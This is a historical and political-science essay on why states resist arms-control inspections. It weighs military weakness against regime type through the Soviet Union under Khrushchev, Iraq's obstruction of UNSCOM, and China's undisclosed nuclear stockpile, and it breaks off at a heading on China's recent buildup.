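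The R-7 was also easy to destroy. It could take 20 hours to prepare for launch, so Military Wiki reasons that bombers could have reached it first and that its safety depended on hidden bases. Khrushchev recalled worrying that reconnaissance planes or satellites could easily find the launch pad, which looked like a huge tabletop. He suggested putting missiles in covered underground shafts, but his engineers told him it would not work, and he dropped the idea until his son read that the Americans were doing it. In the meantime, the few Soviet missiles were exposed, which gave Moscow reason to hide their number and locations.

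The Americans found out anyway in July 1956, when the U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet defences, photographed nine long-range bomber bases. There were no Bisons at any of them, according to the C&E Museum, a Canadian military museum. The White House used the evidence to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers, but the argument in Congress continued because the CIA could not reveal the source of its new figures.

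The missile question took longer to settle. From the summer of 1961, Corona satellites returned good pictures of Soviet sites, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, supplied documents on the missile programme's problems. Weapons and Warfare notes that analysts were slow to accept evidence so different from what they had expected. By September, US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of the Soviet force to at most 25 intercontinental missiles, and the United States was well ahead.

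Khrushchev had feared that the Americans might attack if they learned how weak he was. They discovered the weakness of his bomber force in 1956 and of his missile force in 1961, and they did not attack. The first discovery even led them to buy fewer bombers than they otherwise might have, whereas the Soviet bluff had encouraged the American build-up it was supposed to offset. But Khrushchev could not have known this in advance, and a government that thinks exposure might bring a nuclear attack has little reason to take the risk.

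### Khrushchev's explanation

The former leader gave his reasons in memoirs that he dictated between 1967 and his death in 1971. In 1959 he had discussed disarmament with Eisenhower at Camp David, the presidential retreat. Khrushchev (1974), in *Khrushchev Remembers*, recalled that the Americans would accept a ban on making and testing nuclear weapons only with international controls, including reconnaissance flights. He listed three objections:

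- The United States had more nuclear weapons and better means of delivering them.
- American bases surrounded the Soviet Union, while Soviet bombers could not reach the United States.
- Instruments outside a country can detect its nuclear tests, and the Americans already had installations all round the Soviet border.

He also said that he and Marshal Zhukov, his defence minister until 1957, had agreed in principle to allow inspectors in the border regions and flights a certain distance inside the frontier. But they would not let inspectors travel all over the country, because "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position" and might have been tempted to attack.

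By the time he dictated his memoirs, Khrushchev thought the danger had passed, because the Soviet Union could now destroy the main American cities. He therefore favoured inspection along the western borders and at all military bases, especially airfields. Inspectors could also visit arms factories, at first only to see finished weapons come off the line. He was not much impressed by Soviet secrecy anyway, and remembered asking a later defence minister, Malinovsky, why the latest secret figures on the army kept appearing in the foreign press.

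His son, the engineer Sergei Khrushchev, told a similar story about Open Skies in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. Eisenhower had handed out a brochure of sample photographs taken from six miles up. The last showed a man reading a newspaper in his courtyard. The pictures convinced the elder Khrushchev that he must keep American planes out. Western leaders suspected that he was hiding something very dangerous, but his son wrote that the secret was that the Soviets "had nothing to hide".

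Pride was also a motive. Soviet radar detected the first U-2 flight in July 1956, but Khrushchev was reluctant to complain because he imagined the Americans laughing at his inability to stop it. He did not raise the flights at Camp David either. A leader who hates being seen as helpless may refuse inspection even when he does not expect an attack, and the memoirs do not let us cleanly separate this pride from fear of attack.

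### How far to trust the memoirs

The tapes are almost certainly genuine. Jerrold Schecter, who helped acquire them for Time, wrote in Nieman Reports that the magazine had the voice compared with a recording of Khrushchev speaking at the United Nations. Some people had doubts when the first volume came out in 1970. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found little new in it and mentioned detailed stories of KGB involvement. Khrushchev's associates had also removed some passages before the material reached the West.

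Authentic tapes can still contain untrue statements. In his foreword to the second volume, the British writer Edward Crankshaw called the memoirs an apologia full of evasions and "downright lies", and said their value lay in the state of mind they revealed. Khrushchev had an obvious reason to shape his account of inspection, because he was urging his successors to spend less on arms and accept controls. His case was stronger if his own refusal had been right in 1959 but was no longer necessary. Sergei Khrushchev's version adds detail but is hardly independent of his father's.

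But the admission of weakness was awkward for Khrushchev, who had spent years telling the world the opposite. He conceded in the same memoirs that his claim to have an anti-missile weapon that could "hit a fly" had been rhetoric, meant to make the other side think twice.

Coe and Vaynman note that internal Soviet discussions from these years are not readily available, so they rely on public statements and American assessments. In a 1959 proposal to the United Nations, the Soviet Union acknowledged that inspection was necessary but warned that, until disarmament was complete, what inspectors saw might be used against its security. It suggested tying the amount of inspection to the amount of disarmament. A top-secret paper prepared for the US arms control agency in 1963 concluded that the main Soviet worry was military, since access to Soviet territory might reveal targets and improve an American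 first strike. Both documents are consistent with Khrushchev's account and date from before he lost power.

The inspections Moscow was willing to allow also fit his account reasonably well. In November 1956 it proposed aerial photography of a belt reaching 800 kilometres either side of the line between the two alliances in Europe. The belt would have covered the armies facing each other, where the Soviet side was strong, but very little of the Soviet Union itself. In 1959 it agreed to inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to lose. A government opposed to inspection on principle would probably not have agreed to either.

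### Secrets that no bomber could use

Soviet secrecy was much older than the missile gap, though, and much of it had nothing to do with bombers or missiles. The government denied the famine of 1932–33 while it was happening, and for two decades it published grain figures based on the crop standing in the fields, which made harvests look larger than they were. Its mapmakers moved rivers, roads and towns on maps sold to the public, which the country's chief cartographer admitted only in 1988. The false maps might have misled a bomber crew, but hiding the true grain harvest had no obvious use against an enemy air force.

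The Soviet government also kept accidents secret. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a plutonium plant in the Urals, and the government did not acknowledge it until 1989. In October 1960 a missile blew up on its launch pad and killed dozens of people, among them Marshal Nedelin, the head of the missile forces. Officials announced that he had died in a plane crash. News of the disaster might have led an enemy to draw conclusions about Soviet missiles, and Soviet citizens to draw conclusions about their government.

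Soviet secrecy extended to the armed forces themselves. When Khrushchev visited the Black Sea Fleet in the 1950s, a commander explained how he would sink the enemy's ships, and Khrushchev asked how he would deal with missiles launched from aircraft. The commander had never heard of such missiles because information about them was classified, even though the Soviet Union had them itself. This kind of secrecy weakened the country. Khrushchev evidently saw the problem, because the leadership decided soon afterwards to tell its commanders more.

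Some American officials also saw a political motive behind the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors. The 1963 paper listed, as a secondary concern, the Soviet leaders' "fundamental objection" to a source of authority on their territory that they did not control. In 1951 CIA analysts had expected the United States to pick up more incidental information from inspections than the Soviet Union would, on matters such as economic conditions and the quality of training, because the Soviet Union made so little of this public. The military and political motives are hard to separate.

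The weakness account is harder to reconcile with Soviet policy after Khrushchev's fall. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States, most of them in hardened silos, and a growing fleet of missile submarines, so its deterrent could survive an attack. By Khrushchev's reasoning, the leadership could now have admitted inspectors, yet it accepted none on Soviet territory under any arms agreement until the late 1980s.

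Part of the explanation is that the Americans had stopped asking for inspections. They could count silos and submarines by satellite, so the first strategic arms agreements, in 1972, did without inspectors. But inspections did come up in the negotiations on chemical weapons, and the Soviet delegation insisted until the mid-1980s that they be voluntary, even though the Soviet Union was not obviously the weaker side in those weapons. Weakness explains the refusals of the 1950s well, but a closed political system and the habits it had formed better explain those of the 1970s.

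### The reversal of 1985–87

Moscow changed its mind while its relative position was getting worse, which is when a simple version of the weakness account predicts more secrecy. The economy was stagnating, and outside scholars estimated that the military was taking 15 to 17% of national output. When the Politburo discussed inspections in August 1986, Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, argued much as the British Admiralty had in 1932. He warned that foreign inspectors would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet negotiators then offered to let inspectors inside missile factories, when the Americans had asked only to stand at the gates, though Coe and Vaynman suspect that some of these offers were bluffs.

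The regime account fits the direction of this change, since censorship was loosening under Mikhail Gorbachev. It fits the timing less well, because in August 1986 the country was still a one-party state and its first competitive elections were more than two years away. Coe and Vaynman instead argue that the leaders changed course because they concluded that their officers were mostly covering up waste, so inspection would not alter the balance of power. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later described the old resistance as "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". But this explanation also depends on the political system. Officers could hide waste from their own rulers because no newspaper or parliament could look for it, and Gorbachev stood to gain from foreign inspectors exposing it.

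## Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq under Saddam Hussein was both a dictatorship and far weaker than the United States, so its obstruction of inspectors cannot by itself show whether regime type or military weakness explains such resistance. But the evidence of its reasons is unusually good, because Saddam habitually recorded meetings with his advisers. American-led forces captured the recordings, along with millions of pages of documents, when they invaded in 2003. Unlike Khrushchev's account, which he gave years later to a foreign audience, the tapes contain what Iraqi officials said to one another at the time. They suggest that by the late 1990s Saddam was protecting himself more than his army.

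### The price of a ceasefire

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out early the next year. In April 1991 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would supervise the destruction of the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would handle the nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association, the burden of proof lay with Iraq. It had to declare what it had, and inspectors would check the declarations before the Security Council decided whether to lift the trade sanctions. Iraq badly needed the sanctions lifted, because before the war it had imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals.

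Britain in 1932 and the Soviet Union in 1955 could refuse outright, but Iraq had lost a war, and a further resolution demanded "immediate, unconditional, and unrestricted access". It therefore let inspectors into the country but obstructed them at particular sites. The choice of sites is a clue to what the government was protecting, which makes the case more informative than a flat refusal.

At first, Iraq resisted inspections to protect its weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had declared only part of its missile and chemical programmes and had tried to hide the nuclear and biological ones. But the inspections were more thorough than Saddam Hussein had expected. In July 1991 he told Hussein Kamil, the son-in-law who ran his arms industry, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in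 secret. Iraq kept no proper record of the destruction and so could not prove it later.

Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraqi officials feared what he would reveal, so they moved truckloads of hidden documents to his chicken farm and sent the inspectors there to find them. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as though someone had just thrown dirt over them. Iraq also had to admit that it had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, which it had denied a month earlier.

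Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. After the invasion, American forces found leftover chemical munitions from the 1980s but no arsenal. Iraq's new missiles did exceed the permitted range by about 30 kilometres. Many of Saddam's aides also believed that he meant to restart the banned programmes once sanctions ended, though some had inferred this without hearing him say it. Yet the worst confrontations over access came after 1995, when Iraq had much less left to hide.

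### Palaces and bodyguards

In a 2018 study using the captured recordings and documents, the political scientist Gregory Koblentz argued that these confrontations arose because Saddam was shielding the organisations that kept him in power. According to Coe and Vaynman's account of the study, almost every visit Iraq obstructed was to a site connected with Saddam's own safety, chiefly his palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organization. These sites also caused the most trouble in negotiations.

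The Special Security Organization guarded Saddam and his palaces and watched the best army units for disloyalty. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont 2023) describes its main job as spying on other spies and ruling party members to prevent a coup. Because Saddam trusted it more than any other agency, he also used it to hide weapons in 1991.

UNSCOM had good reason to seek access, because what it found at the chicken farm had convinced it that people at the top had organised the deception. From 1996 it looked for the documents and officers involved. But an inspector who found out who had moved the warheads, and how they took their orders, would also learn much about the men who protected Saddam. The palaces posed the same problem, because they were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, and Saddam lived in them.

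On the tapes, senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime's internal security. Two senior officers of the Special Security Organization later told the Iraq Survey Group that, before a visit, its staff had to hide Saddam's orders, papers about his family, personnel lists, financial data and contingency war plans. Staff kept the papers at home and brought them back after the inspectors left. Apart from the war plans, most of this material would have been more useful to someone planning a coup than to a foreign military.

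A few obstructions had causes largely unrelated to Saddam's bodyguards. In July 1998 inspectors at air force headquarters found a paper recording how many chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and Iraqi officials snatched it back. The official in charge of dealing with the inspectors said the leadership feared that Iran would use such papers to claim damages. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, said the delivery methods the paper described were a matter of national security.

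### Spies on the inspection teams

Saddam had reason to think that inspectors might help overthrow him. Throughout the 1990s the United States covertly supported his opponents inside Iraq, and several coup plots and assassination attempts failed. Koblentz found that the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Even an honest inspector's notes on a palace could help the plotters if an American agency passed them on.

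In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections may reveal too much for the host to accept. Iraq faced this danger, except that the likely attacker was an Iraqi officer with American help.

Iraq's response fits a fear of espionage. In the autumn of 1997 Iraq banned American inspectors and threatened to shoot down the U-2 aircraft that photographed sites for UNSCOM. When inspections ended in December 1998, Vice President Ramadan called UNSCOM a "commission of spies". But Iraq also spied on the inspectors, partly to cheat. Its agents bugged their hotel rooms and intercepted their phone calls to learn which site was next, so that staff could clear it before the inspectors arrived.

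American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. At the United Nations in February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell cited intercepted messages in which Iraqi officers ordered a site cleaned before inspectors arrived. Helfont writes that the full Iraqi records show the officers were worried that residue from a programme that had ended long before would set off a false alarm. The WMD Commission, the official American inquiry into the intelligence, did not blame analysts for suspecting from Saddam's conduct that he had kept weapons, but still judged their work a major failure. A 2006 CIA review, published by the National Security Archive (2012), faulted the agency's analysts for not considering how "a paranoid dictatorship" would see events.

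### Did Saddam want Iran to wonder?

An older explanation is that Saddam disarmed but left this in doubt to deter Iran from attacking. This is a version of the weakness account, since Saddam, with his army wrecked, would have been using secrecy to look stronger than he was.

An FBI agent questioned Saddam Hussein for weeks after his capture, and the National Security Archive (2013) summarises him as having said that he lied about his weapons to keep Iran guessing. An Iraqi general interviewed for an American study called the policy "deterrence by doubt", and several senior officials said they had thought Iraq might still have weapons somewhere. The motive is plausible because Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq from Iran's massed infantry in the 1980s, and he told his secretary that Iran's nuclear programme worried him.

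The records from before the invasion do not support this explanation. For a decade Iraq told the world that it had no banned weapons. Saddam told his colleagues the same thing in private. In a 1998 meeting he worried that they might suspect him of keeping chemical weapons and missiles, and assured them: "We have nothing; not even one screw." Helfont reports that scholars have found no trace of a policy of ambiguity in the captured archives, and that the general later withdrew his claim, saying Western press reports had influenced him.

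The pattern of obstruction also doesn't fit a bluff aimed at Iran. Iraq obstructed access to palaces and the offices of a bodyguard service, but closing missile bases and chemical plants would have raised Iranian suspicions at least as well. Saddam may have welcomed any doubts Iran happened to have, which would fit what he told the FBI. But he gave that account as a prisoner explaining a disaster, and the recordings from the 1990s are better evidence of his aims at the time.

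### Sanctions with or without inspectors

Saddam also came to believe that cooperation would gain him nothing. *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly 2025) traces this belief through the recordings. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping the sanctions would end, but they stayed in place. Iraq's admissions in 1995 were its most honest up to then, but they made inspectors more suspicious.

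American policy then removed much of Iraq's remaining incentive to cooperate with inspectors. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in March 1997 that she did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made the overthrow of Saddam's government official policy. Saddam told his advisers that the choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them. Iraq had stopped cooperating that August. It briefly resumed, but the inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British bombing.

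Braut-Hegghammer (2020) adds in *Cheater's Dilemma* that both denial and disclosure kept the sanctions in place, and that the leadership struggled to get its own officials to carry out its policy. Even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, some officials behaved as if they had something to hide. If officials turned inspectors away without orders because they were afraid, their obstruction was a product of dictatorship, but it is weak evidence of what Saddam wanted.

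Pauly accepts that fear for the regime mattered, but mainly in the late 1990s and especially after 1998. For the earlier years, Pauly gives more weight to the missing reward. The two explanations are fairly compatible. The missing reward best explains why Iraq gave up on inspections in 1998, and Koblentz's explanation accounts for its resistance at palaces and security offices while inspections continued.

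Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the risk to his security, Saddam would have had no reason to refuse inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The lack of a reward for complying is a bigger problem for this conclusion. In November 2002, under threat of an American invasion, Iraq readmitted inspectors under a resolution that gave them access to every site, including the palaces. Hans Blix, who led the new inspection body, UNMOVIC, recalled an almost frantic Iraqi effort to find evidence for his teams. The United States still invaded four months later. Saddam evidently could accept inspectors in his palaces when he thought the alternative was worse, although Iraqi intelligence assigned up to five minders to each inspector.

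### A dictator's secret and a stronger enemy

The weakness account is right about where the danger came from. The United States could bomb Iraq almost at will, and it had the money and agents to support a coup. Saddam would have had much less to fear from an inspection if the strongest state interested in the palaces had been Jordan.

Even with a nuclear arsenal that could survive a first strike, Saddam Hussein would still have had to keep the layout of his palaces from his own officers. The weakness account expects resistance to transparency to ease once a state is strong enough, but a ruler who fears a coup has reason to resist however strong his military becomes.

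The regime account explains why Saddam Hussein's security arrangements were so sensitive. Democracies also keep their leaders' routines secret, but an enemy gains less from killing an elected prime minister because a successor takes office under the same constitution. A democracy would also have little reason to make one agency responsible for guarding the leader, watching the army and hiding weapons. In Iraq one agency did all three, so inspectors could not investigate how it hid weapons without exposing how it guarded Saddam and watched the army.

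However, Iraq's closed political system does not by itself explain its resistance to inspections. The same dictatorship accepted monitoring of its factories and laboratories for years, and it feared palace inspections because of a real campaign to remove its leader. Iraq therefore supports a narrower claim than either the regime-type or the military-weakness explanation, that a ruler who depends on a secret personal guard will resist inspections near that guard when a powerful rival wants to remove him. The case is weaker evidence about states where another party official would take power if the leader died.

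### Keeping inspectors separate from spies

Later inspection schemes can limit where inspectors go. In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan agreed special rules with Iraq for visits to presidential sites, and tension eased for several months. The arrangement broke down over other matters. In June news leaked that laboratories had found traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of warheads that Iraq said it had never filled with chemicals, and the quarrel at air force headquarters followed in July. The special rules appear to have helped with access to the presidential sites, but they could not settle what had happened to the old weapons.

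Such limits also create hiding places. In 2002 the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* argued that the restrictions Iraq had negotiated had weakened the original inspections. A palace complex big enough for a laboratory is a serious gap in inspections. Restricting what inspectors may record instead of where they may go helps with this problem. For example, they could take samples and look for laboratory equipment in a palace without photographing guard posts or keeping floor plans.

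Another safeguard is to limit inspectors' ties to intelligence services. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that would see whatever it needed and report only whether the state was complying. A promise of neutrality is not enough, because UNSCOM was supposed to be independent but American intelligence reportedly penetrated it. An inspection body could employ its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments, bar serving intelligence officers, and withhold raw notes and photographs from member states. It would probably still need tips from intelligence services to find what a government had hidden, but it could accept information without sharing any in return.

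These rules limit the expertise available to inspectors, because many of the people who know what a secret weapons programme looks like have worked for governments that run them. Starting a new inspection body is also difficult. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, thought that UNMOVIC lacked UNSCOM's competence and experience, according to Responsible Statecraft (2023). The inspected state also has no sure way to check that inspectors are following the rules. Iraqi intelligence believed that every foreigner in the country was spying on Saddam's security or on the military, and would have been hard to persuade otherwise after the 1990s.

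## China's small arsenal, 1964 to 2019

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964 and immediately promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It did not say how many it meant to build, and over the next 55 years it never published a total. The Communist Party ruled throughout, and the arsenal stayed far smaller than the American one, so the regime-type and military-weakness explanations both predict this secrecy. They may still make different predictions about which facts China hid and from whom.

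### A force that mostly could not reach America

China's real position was close to the earlier example of a state with 20 missiles. *China's Nuclear Modernization and the End of Nuclear Opacity*, a 2014 article in The Diplomat, reports that until 2006 the DF-5A was the only Chinese missile that could carry a warhead to the continental United States, and that China had about 20 of them. They stood in fixed silos and took hours to fuel. The table compares Wu's list of Chinese weapons and their ranges with later counts.

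| Decade | New means of delivery | Missiles able to reach the continental United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | H-6 bomber; DF-2A missile (1,250 km) | None |
| 1970s | DF-3 (2,650 km) | None |
| 1980s | DF-5 (12,000 km); DF-4 (4,750 km) | Very few |
| 1990s | DF-5A (13,000 km) | Up to about 20 |
| 2000s | DF-31A (11,200 km), on mobile launchers | About 20 until 2006 |
| 2010s | More DF-31As | About 40 in 2014; fewer than 90 in 2019 |

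The last figure is the Pentagon's 2019 count of 90 intercontinental missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon's 2019 China Report* (2019). The count included the old DF-4, which could not reach the American mainland.

Estimates of the whole stockpile varied more. SIPRI put it at 402 warheads in January 2003. Ten years later Wu used a figure of about 240 and checked it against China's estimated stock of nuclear explosive material. The 1.8 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for 450 warheads at 4 kg each, and the 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium would be enough for 640 at 25 kg each. After allowing for a reserve, Wu arrived at 200 to 300. The Federation of American Scientists estimated 290 for 2019. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2019* (Kristensen and Korda 2019) reports that the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the number in the "low couple of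 hundreds".

Before 2006, only 5 to 8% of China's stockpile could reach the continental United States, depending on the estimate and assuming each DF-5A carried one warhead. China had built most of its force for other targets. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that Chinese leaders designed the 1980s force to hit Soviet cities, at a time when the United States was almost an ally. Once the force could do that, they stopped producing nuclear explosive material.

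China had reason to fear a disarming strike. In 1969, after fighting on the Soviet border, Premier Zhou Enlai said he had heard that Moscow was planning to attack China's nuclear bases, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a collection of essays by Chinese specialists. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu later modelled first strikes by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured. This evidence of China's weakness is not inferred from its secrecy.

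### What China showed

The Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin described his country's practice in an appendix to SIPRI's *NWS and the Transparency Dilemma*, published in 2003. Li distinguished five kinds of nuclear transparency, and China treated each differently:

- It announced its strategy, including the no-first-use pledge and the aim of keeping a small force for deterrence only.
- It usually announced new types of weapon, such as its first hydrogen bomb, and showed missiles in parades.
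- It never gave the number of its weapons, its stock of nuclear explosive material or its rate of production.
- It explained most missile tests and similar activities, but only afterwards.
- It wanted strict treaty rules for site visits but was generous with voluntary ones.

In 2004 the government said, without giving numbers, that China had the smallest arsenal of the nuclear-weapon states. Taken literally, this meant that China's arsenal was smaller than Britain's, but in 2003 SIPRI had estimated that Britain had 185 warheads, less than half its estimate for China.

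China also published no plans for its future forces, and some of what foreigners wanted to see may not have existed. The Chinese analyst Fan Jishe, writing for the Hiroshima Report (2013), described Chinese nuclear policy as vague political guidance that the government did not regularly review. China had mastered the neutron bomb in the 1980s without deciding whether to deploy it, so it could not have said what the weapon was for.

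### Doubt as a deterrent

In official papers, China bases its argument on equal security. In 1991 it told the UN Disarmament Commission that transparency should not reduce any state's security. In 1993 Peng Qingyuan, a senior member of China's legislature, added that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals should disclose first. The wording has barely changed since. In a 2026 report, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country practises "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security".

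Li explained that this policy protected China's long-range missiles. They did not move, so their safety depended on doubt about their number, which Li called quantitative ambiguity, and the government neither confirmed nor denied foreign counts. Mobile missiles rely instead on doubt about their location, or geographical ambiguity. Li expected China to be freer to disclose numbers once it had deployed mobile missiles.

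Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* develops the idea into a theory of deterrence. A state can be sure of retaliating if it builds a very large arsenal, always keeps a quiet submarine at sea, keeps missiles ready to launch on warning, or keeps mobile missiles moving at random. China did none of these things, and it stored most of its warheads apart from the missiles. It relied on first-strike uncertainty, the attacker's doubt about whether a first strike would succeed, but Wu thinks a trace of doubt is not enough. Adversaries began to credit China with a deterrent once its weapons could reach them and were partly protected by mobility and concealment.

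Other Chinese writers turned this into a rule about strong and weak states. In 2012 a researcher at a Chinese institute wrote in Beijing Review that showing military forces helps a strong state deter others but makes a weak state more vulnerable. The researcher illustrated this with the old story of the empty fortress, in which a commander makes an undefended fortress look like an ambush. Teng (2010), in *Transparency Conceals Fear*, likewise presents secrecy as customary for any country with few nuclear weapons.

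That was not true of every small nuclear power. France had already said that it had no more than 300 warheads, and Britain gave a total of 225 around the time Teng was writing, according to Pacific Forum (2019). Wu reasonably argues in the Carnegie Endowment volume that Britain and France can safely publish a total because they keep quiet submarines at sea. The Chinese argument is therefore stronger as a claim about arsenals vulnerable to attack than about small ones.

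### Intentions before capabilities

When Americans asked for numbers, Chinese officials replied that they had already disclosed what mattered most, their strategic intent. Major General Qian Lihua of the defence ministry said in 2009 that openness about intent was the most important kind. Most Chinese scholars agree, according to Wu's Carnegie Endowment chapter. They point out that the United States worries about North Korea's nuclear weapons but not about Britain's, and conclude that capabilities matter only between states that distrust each other, so states need to build trust before they disclose data about their arsenals. Western critics object, as Grand does, that intentions can change, and add that arsenals change much more slowly.

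China's position also relied on information about its capabilities. Li cited foreign estimates of China's forces as evidence that the no-first-use pledge was sincere. But China would not confirm those estimates, and a Chinese security analyst quoted in China Daily's *Warhead stockpile 'defensive'* (2013) dismissed SIPRI's figures as lacking authoritative sources.

Assurances about the future were even weaker. Teng wrote in 2010 that China would not go against the trend by enlarging its arsenal, yet the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. Teng may well have been sincere, but the critics object that sincere intentions can change.

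### Could the Americans find the missiles anyway?

The Americans probably knew where some of the missiles were. Wu notes that Chinese silos, unlike American and Russian ones, could not be seen on Google Earth, but concedes that American reconnaissance satellites might find them. Mobile missiles were harder to track. In the 1991 Gulf War the American-led coalition made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and there is no evidence that it destroyed a single mobile launcher. Wu warns against drawing much comfort from this, because the United States watched China's nuclear weapons far more closely. Chinese launchers also travelled with conspicuous service trucks and could fire only from sites surveyed in advance.

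American counts were also uncertain. Between 2018 and 2019 the Pentagon's estimate of Chinese intercontinental launchers rose from 50–75 to 90, an increase of 15 to 40 in a year, but the Federation of American Scientists suspected the true total was lower. Secrecy about exact numbers and locations therefore still had some value.

It is harder to see what China gained by hiding the rough total, which American intelligence had largely worked out. Wu thinks that announcing a ceiling of 300 or 500 warheads would not have helped an attacker, and recommended that China publish one. China's silence left room for claims that it had thousands of warheads, which Wu considers baseless. The government may have feared that one disclosure would lead to demands for more, a worry that Grand describes in general terms in the same SIPRI volume as Li's appendix.

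### Secrets that foreigners already knew

China also kept secrets that could hardly have helped an attacker. The headquarters of the Second Artillery, the force that operated its missiles, was not on any map, even though two American defence secretaries, Donald Rumsfeld and Robert Gates, had visited it. China opened the destroyer *Guangzhou* to the Russian public in 2007 but to its own public only in 2010. Wu's Carnegie Endowment chapter traces such habits to the dangerous early decades of the People's Republic, when the government classified everything military as a state secret. It had no proper declassification procedure, so the secrets accumulated. Fear of a stronger enemy may have started this practice, but it cannot explain why China let the Russian public see the destroyer first.

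China was also very open with a stronger country at times. In the 1980s and 1990s, American scientists visited its test sites and nearly all of its nuclear weapons laboratories. The Chinese hosts knew that some of the visitors were intelligence officers. The exchanges stopped after a US congressional committee accused China, in the 1999 Cox Report, of stealing American warhead designs.

Neither the Chinese political system nor the imbalance in nuclear forces had changed much by then, but relations with Washington had. The weakness account can explain the visits, because the United States had been a partner against Moscow in the 1980s and a laboratory tour does not reveal where the missiles are. The visits are harder to reconcile with the regime account, unless that account applies mainly to what a government tells its own people.

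### India's silence

India is a useful comparison because it is a democracy with an even smaller arsenal. SIPRI estimated that India had 30 to 40 warheads in January 2003 and 150 in January 2020, when China had about 320. India has competitive elections and a private press, but it has not published a total either. Kristensen and Norris (2013) found in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that both countries' stockpiles were harder to estimate than the American and Russian ones. The Diplomat's *Nuclear weapon stockpiles past and present* (2013) adds that there was far less information about India and Pakistan.

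Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States, Britain and France have ever declared their stockpiles, according to SIPRI. All three are democracies, which gives some support to the regime account. But India and Israel are democracies too, so democracy is evidently not enough to make a state declare its stockpile.

Weakness is a plausible reason for India's silence, since its rival China is stronger. A figure large enough to impress Beijing might also alarm Pakistan. And India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it does not face the treaty's review conferences, where other nuclear powers come under pressure to report. India kept its total secret without a closed political system, but such a system could still have been the reason for China's secrecy.

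### Party, army and legislature

Because the Communist Party controlled information, nobody outside the government could make it publish military figures. Most news organisations belonged to the state. In the Carnegie Endowment volume, Wu describes China's military secrecy as a small version of the government's general secrecy. From 2008, a regulation did let citizens request official information. The Beijing city government received 16,888 requests in 2013, but the defence ministry had not published any of the annual reports that the regulation required.

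Legislators did little to fill the gap. Peng, a member of the standing committee of China's legislature, presented principles at the 1993 meeting of foreign parliamentarians that matched the government's position.

Secrecy also divided the military from civilian offices. Departments risked nothing by classifying a document and gained nothing by releasing it. Civilian officials did not always know what they were supposed to keep secret. In 2014 an environmental monitoring centre in Shaanxi province mentioned the DF-41, a missile the government had not acknowledged, in a routine progress report on its website. The site went offline after the news spread.

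All this would make secrecy likely even if China's missiles had been perfectly safe. Records of leaders discussing whether to publish a total could show which motive mattered more, but historians have nothing for China like the British Cabinet papers or Saddam Hussein's tapes. Li and Wu are only a partial substitute, because they were explaining Chinese policy to foreign readers, not making it. Wu calls much of the secrecy excessive, which makes the defence of the rest more credible.

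Li's prediction offers another test. China began deploying the mobile DF-31A in about 2006, but by 2019 it still had not published a total. This counts somewhat against the weakness account. But Wu points out that an attacker could destroy mobile missiles in their garrisons, and in the modelling for 2010, Chinese retaliation was still far from assured. China became more open in other ways, and Li (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, counts transparency among the most obvious recent changes in China's nuclear policy. By then its missiles had become less vulnerable to attack and its society more open, and either change could have led to the greater transparency.

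## China's nuclear buildup since 2020

China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 under the same ruling party. This makes China the best available test of the weakness account, which predicts that a state becomes less secretive once enough of its weapons could survive an attack. This account and the regime account are both easy to fit to events afterwards, so the table sets out beforehand what would count as evidence for or against each.

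| Development | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| China publishes a warhead total or ceiling while party control stays tight | Weakness was the main reason for the silence |
| Independent studies find that enough of the force would survive a first strike, and five years later there is still no total | The political system matters more |
| China publishes a total after its force becomes safe and its politics loosen | Little, because both causes changed |
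| China holds parades, fires test missiles or repeats its no-first-use pledge | Little, because a secretive state of any strength may want to impress its enemies |
| China keeps the positions of submarines and mobile missiles secret | Nothing, because every nuclear power does |

Five years is an arbitrary period, but the test needs some deadline.

### The size of the force

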